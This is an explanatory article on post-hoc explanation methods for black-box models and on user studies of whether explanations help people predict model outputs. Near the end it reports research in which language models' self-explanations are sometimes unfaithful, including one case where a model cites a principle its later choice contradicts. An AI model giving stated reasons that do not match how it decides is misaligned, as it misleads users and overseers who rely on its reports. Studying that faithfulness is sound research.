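# The benefits of post-hoc explanations of black-box models

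## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what benefits are claimed for it?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behaviour, produced after training and without changing the model. A model is a function that takes features of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of an email or a loan applicant's income, and returns a label, a number or some text. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. This process does nothing to make the function readable to people, and large models usually aren't readable.

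People call a model a black box when they cannot follow its path from input to output, either because it is too complicated or because it is secret. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 works, gives the deep neural network, with its hundreds of layers and millions of parameters, as the standard example of a model that is too complicated. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example of a secret one. During the California wildfires of 2018, Google replaced the US Environmental Protection Agency's air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model, which, for all the public knew, could have been simple enough to write on one page. Outsiders can only feed inputs to a secret model and watch the outputs, so they cannot use any method that needs its parameters. Methods that need only inputs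 and outputs work on any model and are called model-agnostic.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc interpretation, which concerns other useful information that can be extracted from it, often without showing how it works. Lipton also gave the main argument for post-hoc interpretation, which is that it lets people interpret opaque models afterwards "without sacrificing predictive performance". For example, a bank might have to choose between a readable scorecard and a neural network that makes fewer errors. If only readable models counted as explainable, the bank would have to accept more errors to get explanations. Post-hoc methods let it explain the network's predictions without changing them, so it keeps the network's accuracy.

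The argument is hard to dispute, since it is true by construction, although the bank may have had no accuracy to lose. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* doubts that high-stakes decisions ever need a black box. The argument also leaves open whether the explanation is any good. Lipton compared post-hoc explanations to the ones people give for their own decisions, which may come from a quite different process than the decisions themselves. University admissions officers have sometimes cited "leadership" or "originality" to cover for racial or gender discrimination. A method that someone tunes until its audience is satisfied could likewise produce plausible but misleading explanations. Lipton's remedy was to require anyone who offers a post-hoc method to name a definite objective and produce evidence that the method achieves it.

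Explanations can also be local or global. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why an applicant got a particular score, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour in general. The global methods that Baker and Xiang (2023) describe in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* include permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values among all the cases in a data set and measures how much worse the predictions get. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature that matters across the whole data set may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa.

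### Fidelity

The basic standard for any of these explanations is fidelity, or faithfulness: how closely the explanation matches what the model really computes. It is easiest to define for a surrogate model, a simple model that someone fits to imitate a complex one. Guidotti and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, measure a surrogate's fidelity the way one would measure accuracy, except that the black box's outputs stand in for the right answers. In symbols, with $f$ the black box, $E$ the surrogate and $\ell$ a penalty for disagreement, the quantity to keep small is

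$$\sum_{x} \ell\bigl(f(x),\,E(x)\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over the inputs of interest. A surrogate that reproduces every mistake of a bad model therefore has poor accuracy and perfect fidelity.

A surrogate can match a model's outputs without showing how the model produces them. Suppose a lending model uses only income, and applicants in rich postcodes nearly all have high incomes. A surrogate that uses only the postcode will agree with the model almost everywhere and still be wrong about what the model uses. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity more strictly, as agreement with the mechanisms behind the prediction.

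That is harder to measure, especially for feature attributions, which score each feature's share in one prediction and so make no predictions of their own to compare. The usual approach, according to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), is to change the high-scoring features and see how far the output moves. The many variants of this approach (*Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, a 2026 review, lists four metrics from a single earlier paper) share a weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observed that an image with its top-scoring pixels scrambled may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could drop for that reason alone. They could not think of an empirical test that distinguished faults in the model from faults in the explanation method or artefacts of the altered data. One way to avoid this problem is to test the explanation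 method on a transparent model, such as a decision tree, where the right answer is known. Passing that check is necessary, but success on a small tree is weak evidence that the method works on a deep network.

### LIME: a straight line near one input

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced one of the most popular methods, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). Their idea is that a model too complex to understand as a whole may still be roughly linear near a single input, so a linear model, which people can understand, can approximate it there. They illustrate this with a model that predicts flu. For one patient, the explanation lists "sneeze" and "headache" as evidence for flu and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, each with a weight. A doctor can compare this list with their medical knowledge.

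1. Rewrite the input as a list of recognisable parts, each present (1) or absent (0). For a text the parts are words. For an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The black box may use quite different features internally.
2. Make a large number of variants by switching off parts at random, which means deleting words or greying out patches.
3. Run the black box on each variant and record its output.
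4. Weight each variant by its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, with at most $K$ parts allowed a non-zero weight. Those weights are the explanation.

The explanation $\xi(x)$ for an input $x$ is the solution of

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g),\qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

$f$ is the black box, $g$ is a candidate from the class $G$ of linear models, $z'$ is a variant written as a list of ones and zeros, and $z$ is the same variant in the format that the black box accepts. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls off. The first term, $\mathcal{L}$, measures how poorly $g$ matches $f$ near $x$. The second, $\Omega$, penalises complexity; in the version above, it is infinite if more than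 $K$ weights are non-zero. On a 2016 laptop, using 5,000 variants to explain one prediction of a random forest, in which 1,000 decision trees voted, took under three seconds. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the method has limits. If a model classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches can express the reason. If the function bends sharply even close to $x$, no straight line fits it well, though the size of the misfit on the sampled variants can be reported with the explanation. The explanation also depends on random sampling and on the choice of $\sigma$ and $K$. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation introduces uncertainty of its own, which a bar chart of word weights does not display.

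### Shapley values and SHAP

A second approach starts from the question of how to divide credit fairly. In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley considered players who earn something together and asked what share each should get. For explanations, the features are the players and the model's output is what they earn. Write $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. With $d$ features in a set $N$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

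$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the amount feature $i$ adds when it joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when all the features are put in random order. So the Shapley value is the average amount a feature adds over all possible orders.

Suppose a model outputs 0 with neither of two features present, 2 with $a$ alone, 1 with $b$ alone and 4 with both. If $a$ is added first, it contributes 2, and $b$ then contributes the remaining 2. If $b$ is added first, it contributes 1, and $a$ then contributes 3. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is $(2+3)/2=2.5$ for $a$ and $(2+1)/2=1.5$ for $b$. These values sum to 4, the full output. The features contribute 2 and 1 on their own, so 1 unit of the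 output appears only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits that unit equally between them. The equal split is a reasonable convention about fairness, but the two scores by themselves don't show that the features interacted.

What recommends the convention is a theorem. Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies four conditions at once: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the shares in each. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, carried this over to explanations. They noticed that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same additive form,

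$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i}\phi_i z_i',$$

and proved that within this class only Shapley values have three properties together. The scores and the offset $\phi_0$ must sum to the model's actual output (local accuracy); a missing feature must score zero (missingness); and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination, its score must not fall (consistency). They named the resulting scores SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. In SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output given the values of the features in $S$. The offset is then the base value, the average output when one knows nothing about the case, and the scores account for the distance from there to the prediction.

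Their theorem puts LIME in an awkward spot, since LIME's weighting of the variants is a rule of thumb and in general breaks local accuracy, consistency or both. The two-feature example shows how. An ordinary regression that gives all four combinations equal weight finds 2.5 for $a$ and 1.5 for $b$, but with an offset of −0.25, so it predicts 3.75 where the model's output is 4. Lundberg and Lee worked out which weights repair this. Their Kernel SHAP gives a variant with $k$ of $d$ features present the weight

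$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{k}\,k\,(d-k)},$$

which is infinite when all features are present or none is, and so forces an exact match at both ends. In the example, the offset must then be 0 and the scores must sum to 4. What remains is to choose $\phi_a$ so as to minimise $(2-\phi_a)^2+(1-(4-\phi_a))^2$, and the answer is 2.5, as before.

Exact calculation becomes impractical as features are added, because each one doubles the number of combinations. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the limit at about 20 features in general, although there is a fast exact algorithm for models built from decision trees. Kernel SHAP and related methods use a sample of the combinations. The deeper difficulty is that a model cannot run with a feature missing, so another value has to replace it. When features are correlated, the choice of replacement changes the scores.

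### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

With access to a network's parameters, one can use a method that takes less computation. The gradient of the output with respect to a pixel measures how fast the output changes as that pixel changes slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed this gradient for every pixel of an image, kept the largest absolute value among the colour channels, and displayed the results as a saliency map. This takes one backward pass through the network. The bright pixels are those where a small change would most affect the score for the class.

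Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, and they often do. In a 2013 localisation contest, they used the maps and a standard segmentation routine to draw boxes around objects. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network's training labels never included an object's position. This is good evidence that the maps carry information about where objects are, but weaker evidence about why the network chose its label, because a network can also rely on the background.

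Gradients have a specific blind spot. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the feature gets no credit, even though it is the only thing that raised the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, is to add up the gradients along the way from a neutral starting point, the baseline $x'$, to the actual input $x$:

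$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying it by the factor in front, 2, gives the feature the full credit of 1. It gets full credit because, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 evaluations approximate the integral. For images, the baseline is often a black picture.

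Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims have since been found, and gives four sets of conditions under which uniqueness does hold. These results do not settle which method to use. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the path. Shapley values give half the credit to each feature because neither raises the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers somewhat subjective.

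The baseline matters just as much. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. Integrated Gradients gives each feature half the credit from a baseline of $(0,0)$, but gives the second feature all of it from a baseline of $(1,0)$. Both calculations are correct and explain the same prediction of the same model, but they compare it with different starting points. Attribution methods also diverge widely on real models. Krishna and colleagues, whose results Sarpong and Commey summarise, compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Anyone who shows a user a single heat map has therefore already made several choices for that user, such as which method and baseline to use.

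### Explanations without scores

A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have granted the loan if they had earned 3,000 more a year.

Language models have made another kind of post-hoc explanation common, the self-explanation, in which the model says in words why it gave an answer. Self-explanations are the easiest kind for a lay person to read, but they come with the least assurance that they are accurate. LIME minimises a measure of infidelity and Shapley values add up to the output, whereas a chatbot generates its reasons as it generates any other text, and no step in that process checks the words against the computation that led to the answer. Lipton raised the problem in 2016 about an earlier system, in which researchers trained a second model to explain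 a game-playing program's moves by imitating human players' explanations. Lipton noted that such explanations may fail to describe the program's decisions, however plausible they appear. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of human self-justification, so we should expect their explanations to be plausible. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) describes fidelity for these models as how well the text reflects the model's reasoning. Measuring it takes a separate test, such as changing the factor that the explanation names and seeing whether the answer changes.

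### Three claims

In one survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state the three benefits that this kind of work most needs to deliver: help for people without technical knowledge, protection against manipulated inputs, and assurance that a model relies on causes.

One claimed benefit is accessibility. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say explainability will clearly "ease the burden" on people without technical training who have to deal with algorithms that at first make no sense to them. Their table of the goals that researchers pursue lists 31 works under accessibility and only 7 under causality. Ribeiro and colleagues explain how the benefit would arise. An explanation reduces a prediction to a handful of weighted features, and people know things about the subject that the model lacks, so a doctor who sees the symptoms behind a diagnosis can judge whether to accept it. The list has to be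 short because no one can take in hundreds of weights, but a shorter list is also a cruder description of the model. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call this the approximation dilemma, and it means that the readers with the least training tend to get the least faithful explanations.

Lipton remarks that a person might feel more at ease with a model they understand, even if the understanding served no purpose. More worryingly, a person may feel at ease with a model and understand nothing about it. Two measures are firmer than this feeling of ease. One is simulatability, here meaning how well a person can predict the model's outputs with the help of the explanation. The other is whether the explanation reduces overreliance, which is the acceptance of wrong outputs.

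The other two claims appear in the survey's introduction, among the reasons to make interpretability a design goal. It says that interpretability aids robustness "by highlighting potential adversarial perturbations that could change the prediction", and that it can serve as insurance that only meaningful variables produce the output, "guaranteeing that an underlying truthful causality exists in the model reasoning". A few pages later, however, the survey reserves "interpretability" for a property of the model itself and uses "explainability" for procedures that clarify a model's workings, including post-hoc ones. Read strictly, the introduction therefore claims these benefits for models that are readable by design. Separate evidence is needed to show that LIME or SHAP provides them.

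An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to an input that causes a model to make a mistake. The survey mentions a stop sign with slight alterations that led vehicles' vision systems to mistake it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Explanations might help against this in two ways, and each needs its own evidence.

One claimed benefit of post-hoc explanations is that they help developers find a model's weak points before anyone exploits them. A gradient map, for example, marks the pixels where the smallest change has the most effect, and a developer who knows them can try to harden the model. The map is just as useful to an attacker, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues concede that explanations can help to produce more effective attacks. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretation could predict problems before they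 arise, from a full understanding of a model's weaknesses, but only if interpretability methods first yield claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Baker and Xiang make a much stronger claim, concluding from their literature review that explainable AI can ensure robustness.

The other way is to detect altered inputs as they arrive. The model itself may remain just as vulnerable, but this approach can work if altered inputs differ detectably from clean ones. The survey describes one such detector, which treats an image as adversarial if the network's internal representations of it lie far from those of the training images. A developer could in principle also use explanations to reject inputs whose attributions look abnormal. Such a detector should be judged by how many altered inputs it catches and how many clean ones it rejects, including when the attacker knows about it.

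The claim that "the model relies on causes" also has two meanings. It can mean that the explanation correctly identifies which features affect the model's output, or that those features also cause the outcome in the world. Suppose a model predicts rain from the number of open umbrellas outside an office window. An attribution that gives the umbrellas a high score is correct about the model, because changing the umbrella count in the input changes the forecast, but umbrellas don't cause rain. Anyone who can run the model can check the first meaning by setting a feature to a chosen value and looking at the output. Checking the second requires an experiment in the world, or strong assumptions in place of one, even with full access to the model.

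Barredo Arrieta and colleagues raise an objection to their own guarantee when they discuss causality as a goal. They write that a model "only discovers correlations among the data it learns from" and so may not suffice to reveal cause and effect. They hope only that an explainable model could support the results of proper causal methods, or give a first intuition of where causal relationships might lie. Lipton had reached much the same position, arguing that because unobserved causes can always lie behind two associated variables, interpreting a model can at most suggest causal hypotheses, which scientists would then have to test by experiment.

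## Do explanations help people predict what a model will do?

Someone who understands how a model works should be able to predict what it will do with an input they haven't seen. Researchers therefore test explanations by having people predict a model's outputs, with and without explanations, and comparing how often they are right. The gain in accuracy measures how much the explanations improve simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's outputs.

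Measuring fidelity alone does not show whether people can use an explanation. As Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, a printout of all of a network's parameters would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found that people's ratings of explanations were also a poor guide to whether they would predict a model's output correctly. Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons, and predicted the output for an altered version of the same input. For film reviews, the effect of raising a rating from 4 to 5 lay somewhere between a loss of 2.9 percentage points in accuracy and a gain of 5.2.

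### Two tests and a fair comparison

In a forward simulation test, a participant sees an input and predicts the model's output. In a counterfactual simulation test, the participant sees an input, the model's output and perhaps an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. For a lending model, a forward question is whether it will approve a given applicant, and a counterfactual question is whether it will still reject a rejected applicant whose income rises by 3,000. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed both tests in 2017. Their counterfactual test asked participants to find an alteration that changes the output. Hase and Bansal supplied the alteration and asked only for the result, which is easier to do on a large scale. Researchers have since used both versions.

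A fair test is hard to design because people can predict a model's output well without understanding the model. In a forward test, the explained examples have to be different from the test cases. A LIME explanation, for instance, includes an estimate of the model's output, so a participant who has one for a test case can read off the answer. Participants also have to be compared with people who saw the same examples and outputs but no explanations, since people learn a good deal about a model from its outputs alone. Half of the test cases should be ones that the model gets wrong. If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant can predict its output 90% of the time just by answering every question correctly. Finally, everyone has to answer every question, or a method that gives clear explanations for only a few inputs will look better than it is. Hase and Bansal were the first to combine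 these four precautions.

Colin and colleagues added two controls. First, they put each participant in only one condition. Hase and Bansal's participants had always taken the test without explanations and then repeated it with them, so some of any improvement could have come from practice or from a second look at the same examples. Second, Colin and colleagues gave one group heat maps unrelated to the model. If that group had improved too, real heat maps might have helped only by making people look harder.

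### Census records and film reviews

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates. They required at least one course in computer science or statistics because some explanations involve conditional probabilities. With this background, the participants were non-experts only in a loose sense. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks. One classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used census records to classify people by whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples and predicted the outputs for new cases. Then they studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same cases again.

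Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME.
- Anchor, which finds a short rule that makes the same output very likely whenever the rule applies.
- A decision-boundary method, which changes the input step by step until the output flips.
- A prototype model, which displays the most similar case it has stored. It makes its own predictions by comparing cases, so its explanations are not post-hoc.
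- A combination of the other four.

Without explanations, participants correctly predicted the model's output about 71% of the time on census records and 63% of the time on reviews. LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points on census records, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 20, and by 1 point on reviews. The prototype model raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. No other gain was statistically significant, including any from the combination, which participants had rated among the highest.

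Even the two significant results may be due to chance. Hase and Bansal tested each of the five methods on two kinds of data with two kinds of test, for a total of 20 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, one of those 20 would be significant on average even if no method worked. The study was also so small that it could easily miss a real gain of 5 points, so it is weak evidence that the other methods are useless.

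One test item suggests why a model's behavior on text is difficult to predict. The network had classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Participants had to predict its output when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The output switched to negative. LIME had picked out five words, including all three of these, but gave each a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. Such small weights gave participants little reason to expect the output to change. Anchor's rule was that the output would stay positive as long as "bittersweet" was present, so it didn't apply once that word was replaced. Of the 13 answers given with explanations, 7 were right.

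### Heat maps for photographs

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict the output of a network that labels objects in photographs. Each participant predicted whether the network would report a cat for seven photographs, and whether it would report a horse for another seven. For each prediction, they were shown 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for those 12 photographs. The maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works back from the network's output through its layers to give each pixel a share of the score.

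Participants with heat maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one more correct prediction per 14 photographs. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, four times wrongly, so a participant who answered yes every time would have scored 71%. Participants didn't know this, but a score of 61% still represents little understanding of the network.

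In a study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people learned something from saliency maps about which features an image classifier responded to. Of the features named by people who saw the maps, 84% were ones that a map can highlight, such as legs or an outline, compared with 55% for people who didn't see them. But someone who knows that the classifier responds to legs still doesn't know how much legs affect the output, or what happens when grass hides them. The maps may also have drawn attention away from lighting and contrast, which can affect the output but don't belong to any particular patch of pixels.

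Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. Across all conditions, they correctly predicted 79% of its true detections, but only 47% of its false detections and 37% of its misses. They expected the network to be right in 67% of cases, but it was right in 43%. The test included no photographs in which the network correctly reported nothing, and Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from this breakdown. Still, the most obvious interpretation is that people assume a model detects what they see, and that a few heat maps do not correct this assumption.

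Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. These participants were closer to the general public. In each of three rounds, they studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Most groups saw heat maps for the first five images, but no group saw them for the new ones. Six groups had maps from attribution methods, with a different method for each group, including plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. The study covered three tasks, each with its own participants, and the results differed sharply between tasks.

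In one task, participants predicted the outputs of a model that was supposed to distinguish huskies from wolves but relied on whether the background was snow or grass. Ribeiro and colleagues had used this set-up to test whether explanations expose an untrustworthy model. Averaged over the three rounds, participants without maps were correct 62% of the time. Accuracy was 82% with maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses a network's late layers to mark broad regions of an image. It was 59% with the meaningless maps, so the benefit did not come from extra attention alone. Two other methods also gave significant gains.

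In another task, the model distinguished two plant families by their leaves. Colin and colleagues chose families that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape, so participants had to notice details like veins and edges. Their accuracy was 75% without maps and about 85% with the best ones. Plain gradients were among the most useful maps here but among the least useful in the husky task, which makes it hard to recommend one method in general.

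The last task used a standard image network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Participants without maps correctly predicted its outputs 60% of the time. None of the six methods improved on that, with averages from 54% to 60%.

Colin and colleagues tested three explanations for why heat maps failed to help participants with the fox task. The first was that the maps were less faithful to the model in that task. They measured fidelity in the usual way, by deleting the highest-scoring pixels, and it did not account for the failure. If anything, the more faithful methods were less useful, though that could be a fault of the measure. The second was that the maps were too complicated, but a rough measure of complexity did not distinguish the fox task from the others either. The third was that the highlighted regions of the two classes looked too similar, and this did distinguish the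 fox task. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model. That is enough when the part is a patch of snow, but when it is a fox's ear, the participant still has to work out whether the ear's shape, size or colour matters, since both kinds of fox have ears. This account is plausible, but it rests on three tasks that differ in many other ways.

### Rules or weights

In the studies of heat maps, people saw explanations of single predictions and had to work out the general pattern themselves. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) gave people the general pattern, using a surrogate for the whole model. Some participants got a small decision tree, some got a list of weights to multiply by the feature values and add up, and some got a mixture. The models were neural networks that classified wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility, each from six features.

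The 340 participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service. The study excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension check. Almost half of the people who tried the tutorial therefore did not understand the display well enough to take part, which matters for any claim about accessibility.

Each participant predicted 40 outputs, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. People given a tree were right 79% of the time on mushrooms and 75% on wine with it in view, but 64% on both from memory. People given weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view. On wine, they remembered more useful information than people given trees and scored 72% from memory, but on mushrooms they scored only 66% with the weights in view. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute these differences partly to the data. The features of wine affect quality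 in a roughly additive way, which suits weights, while classifying mushrooms depends on combinations of conditions, which suit a tree.

These surrogates agreed with the networks in 90% of the test cases, so a participant who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90%. Even with the tree on the screen and no more than three comparisons to make, participants scored more than 10 points below that. In a preliminary study, 24 undergraduates thought aloud as they worked. When the explanation was out of sight, one "forgot the factors" apart from the first, and another compared a value with the wrong threshold. The main study had no group that never saw an explanation, so it can show which form of explanation people use better, but not how much either form improves on none.

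In the counterfactual test, participants had to change one feature so that the network's output flipped. On wine, participants given weights succeeded 44% of the time and those given trees 27%. Those given trees made smaller changes, probably because they moved a value just past the tree's threshold. The network's threshold was often different. The tree agreed with the network on nine cases in ten because most cases lie far from any threshold, but the answer to a counterfactual question depends on where the threshold is. So a surrogate can have high fidelity by the usual measure and still mislead people about what would change an outcome.

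### Language models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their own answers in ordinary sentences, so users don't have to interpret a chart. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether reading these self-explanations helps people predict a model's behavior. The study used GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that take a little reasoning, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. For each one, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without seeing its explanation of the original answer and then after seeing it. Most of the students used language models often, but only two knew the research on explanations in depth.

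Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more right answers in 700, which could easily be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This is a bad result for a tool meant to help people judge a model, because people who become much surer but barely more accurate are less able to tell when they might be wrong.

The students' written reasons show where explanations helped. An explanation was useful when it included a general criterion that also answered the follow-up question. It was much less useful when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation depended on. For example, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could not replace the pins in a bowling alley, and its reasons included their shape and weight. The follow-up asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of standard pins. On questions of this type, students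 were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. Explanations sometimes misled students, who relied on a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models instead of students, and the gains were far larger. Explanations raised the average accuracy of GPT-3.5 by about 30 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1, a stronger model, by about 15. Most of this gain came from how refusals were scored. The models could decline to guess, which counted as an error, whereas the students had to answer every question. In one typical condition, explanations raised the share of questions GPT-3.5 attempted from 59% to 91%, and its overall accuracy from 48% to 80%. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 82% to 88%, so the improvement came mainly from answering more questions.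 Its yes-or-no predictions also matched the students' only about 60% of the time, so these results are weak evidence of how much explanations would help people.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test without that flaw. They took 18 language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and asked them for yes-or-no judgments about people described in real data sets, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted the judgment for a similar person from the same data set, who differed in at most two features. They had to answer each time. Since a predictor that is already right 90% of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues also divided each gain by the largest gain possible:

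$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy goes from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%.

Self-explanations improved predictions for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points (normalised gains of 11% to 37%). They also helped more than explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. A good reason for a diagnosis would help predict answers about similar patients whoever wrote it, so the extra benefit of self-explanations is evidence that they contain some information specific to the model that wrote them. This partly addresses the worry that self-explanations only sound plausible.

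However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and steering it into four women. It chose to do nothing, citing a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it steered into the men, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have expected it to do nothing again. The smallest models gave such explanations most often, but the leading models still did so about 6 to 8% of the time.

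### Highlighted text against written reasons

Researchers can explain a language model's answer by asking the model for its reasons, or by computing an attribution and putting the result into words. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two on three small open models, which answered questions about a passage from Wikipedia. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage; no people took part. An attribution method based on SHAP found the parts of the passage that most influenced the original answer, and a fixed template turned them into a sentence beginning "The model mainly relies on".

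| Explanation | Gain in exact predictions (points) |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Reasons written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Attributions helped people predict the model's behavior more than the model's own after-the-fact reasons did, but only when they pointed to a whole sentence. Pointing to a single word barely helped. A language model also rewrote the attribution results as fluent prose, with instructions to add nothing. That version lost most of the benefit, though people might well have preferred to read it.

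Step-by-step reasoning did best, but it is less clearly post-hoc because it comes before the answer and can shape it. It also contains a lot of information about the passage. When Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini the reasoning of one model, Llama 3, and asked it to predict the other two, the gain averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for predicting Llama 3 itself. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from help with the reading task, which would have been useful for predicting any competent model. The remaining quarter is consistent with Mayne and colleagues' finding that self-explanations carry some information about their own model.

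### Language models as substitutes for human readers

Language models are cheaper to use as readers than people, and they make experiments with thousands of explanations practical. But a language model that scores well on a prediction test may have ignored the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. The language models scored above 70% on several data sets even when they got only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour.

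Balancing the test cases did not prevent this. The classifier got half of them wrong, so a reader that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. To reach 70%, it must also have reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Presumably the same texts mislead both systems. This shortcut is a particular problem when the reader is a language model, because a language model and a classifier trained on human writing have more in common than a classifier and a person do.

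Poché and colleagues found that adding explanations changed little. They tried attributions, written reasons and concept explanations, which describe what a classifier has learned in terms of broader themes. The gains were consistent but small for three of the four models that served as readers. In one comparison, one method linked the class "dentist" to words like "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. The readers scored 71.2% with either method. When Poché and colleagues explicitly told the readers to imitate the classifier, their scores generally fell.

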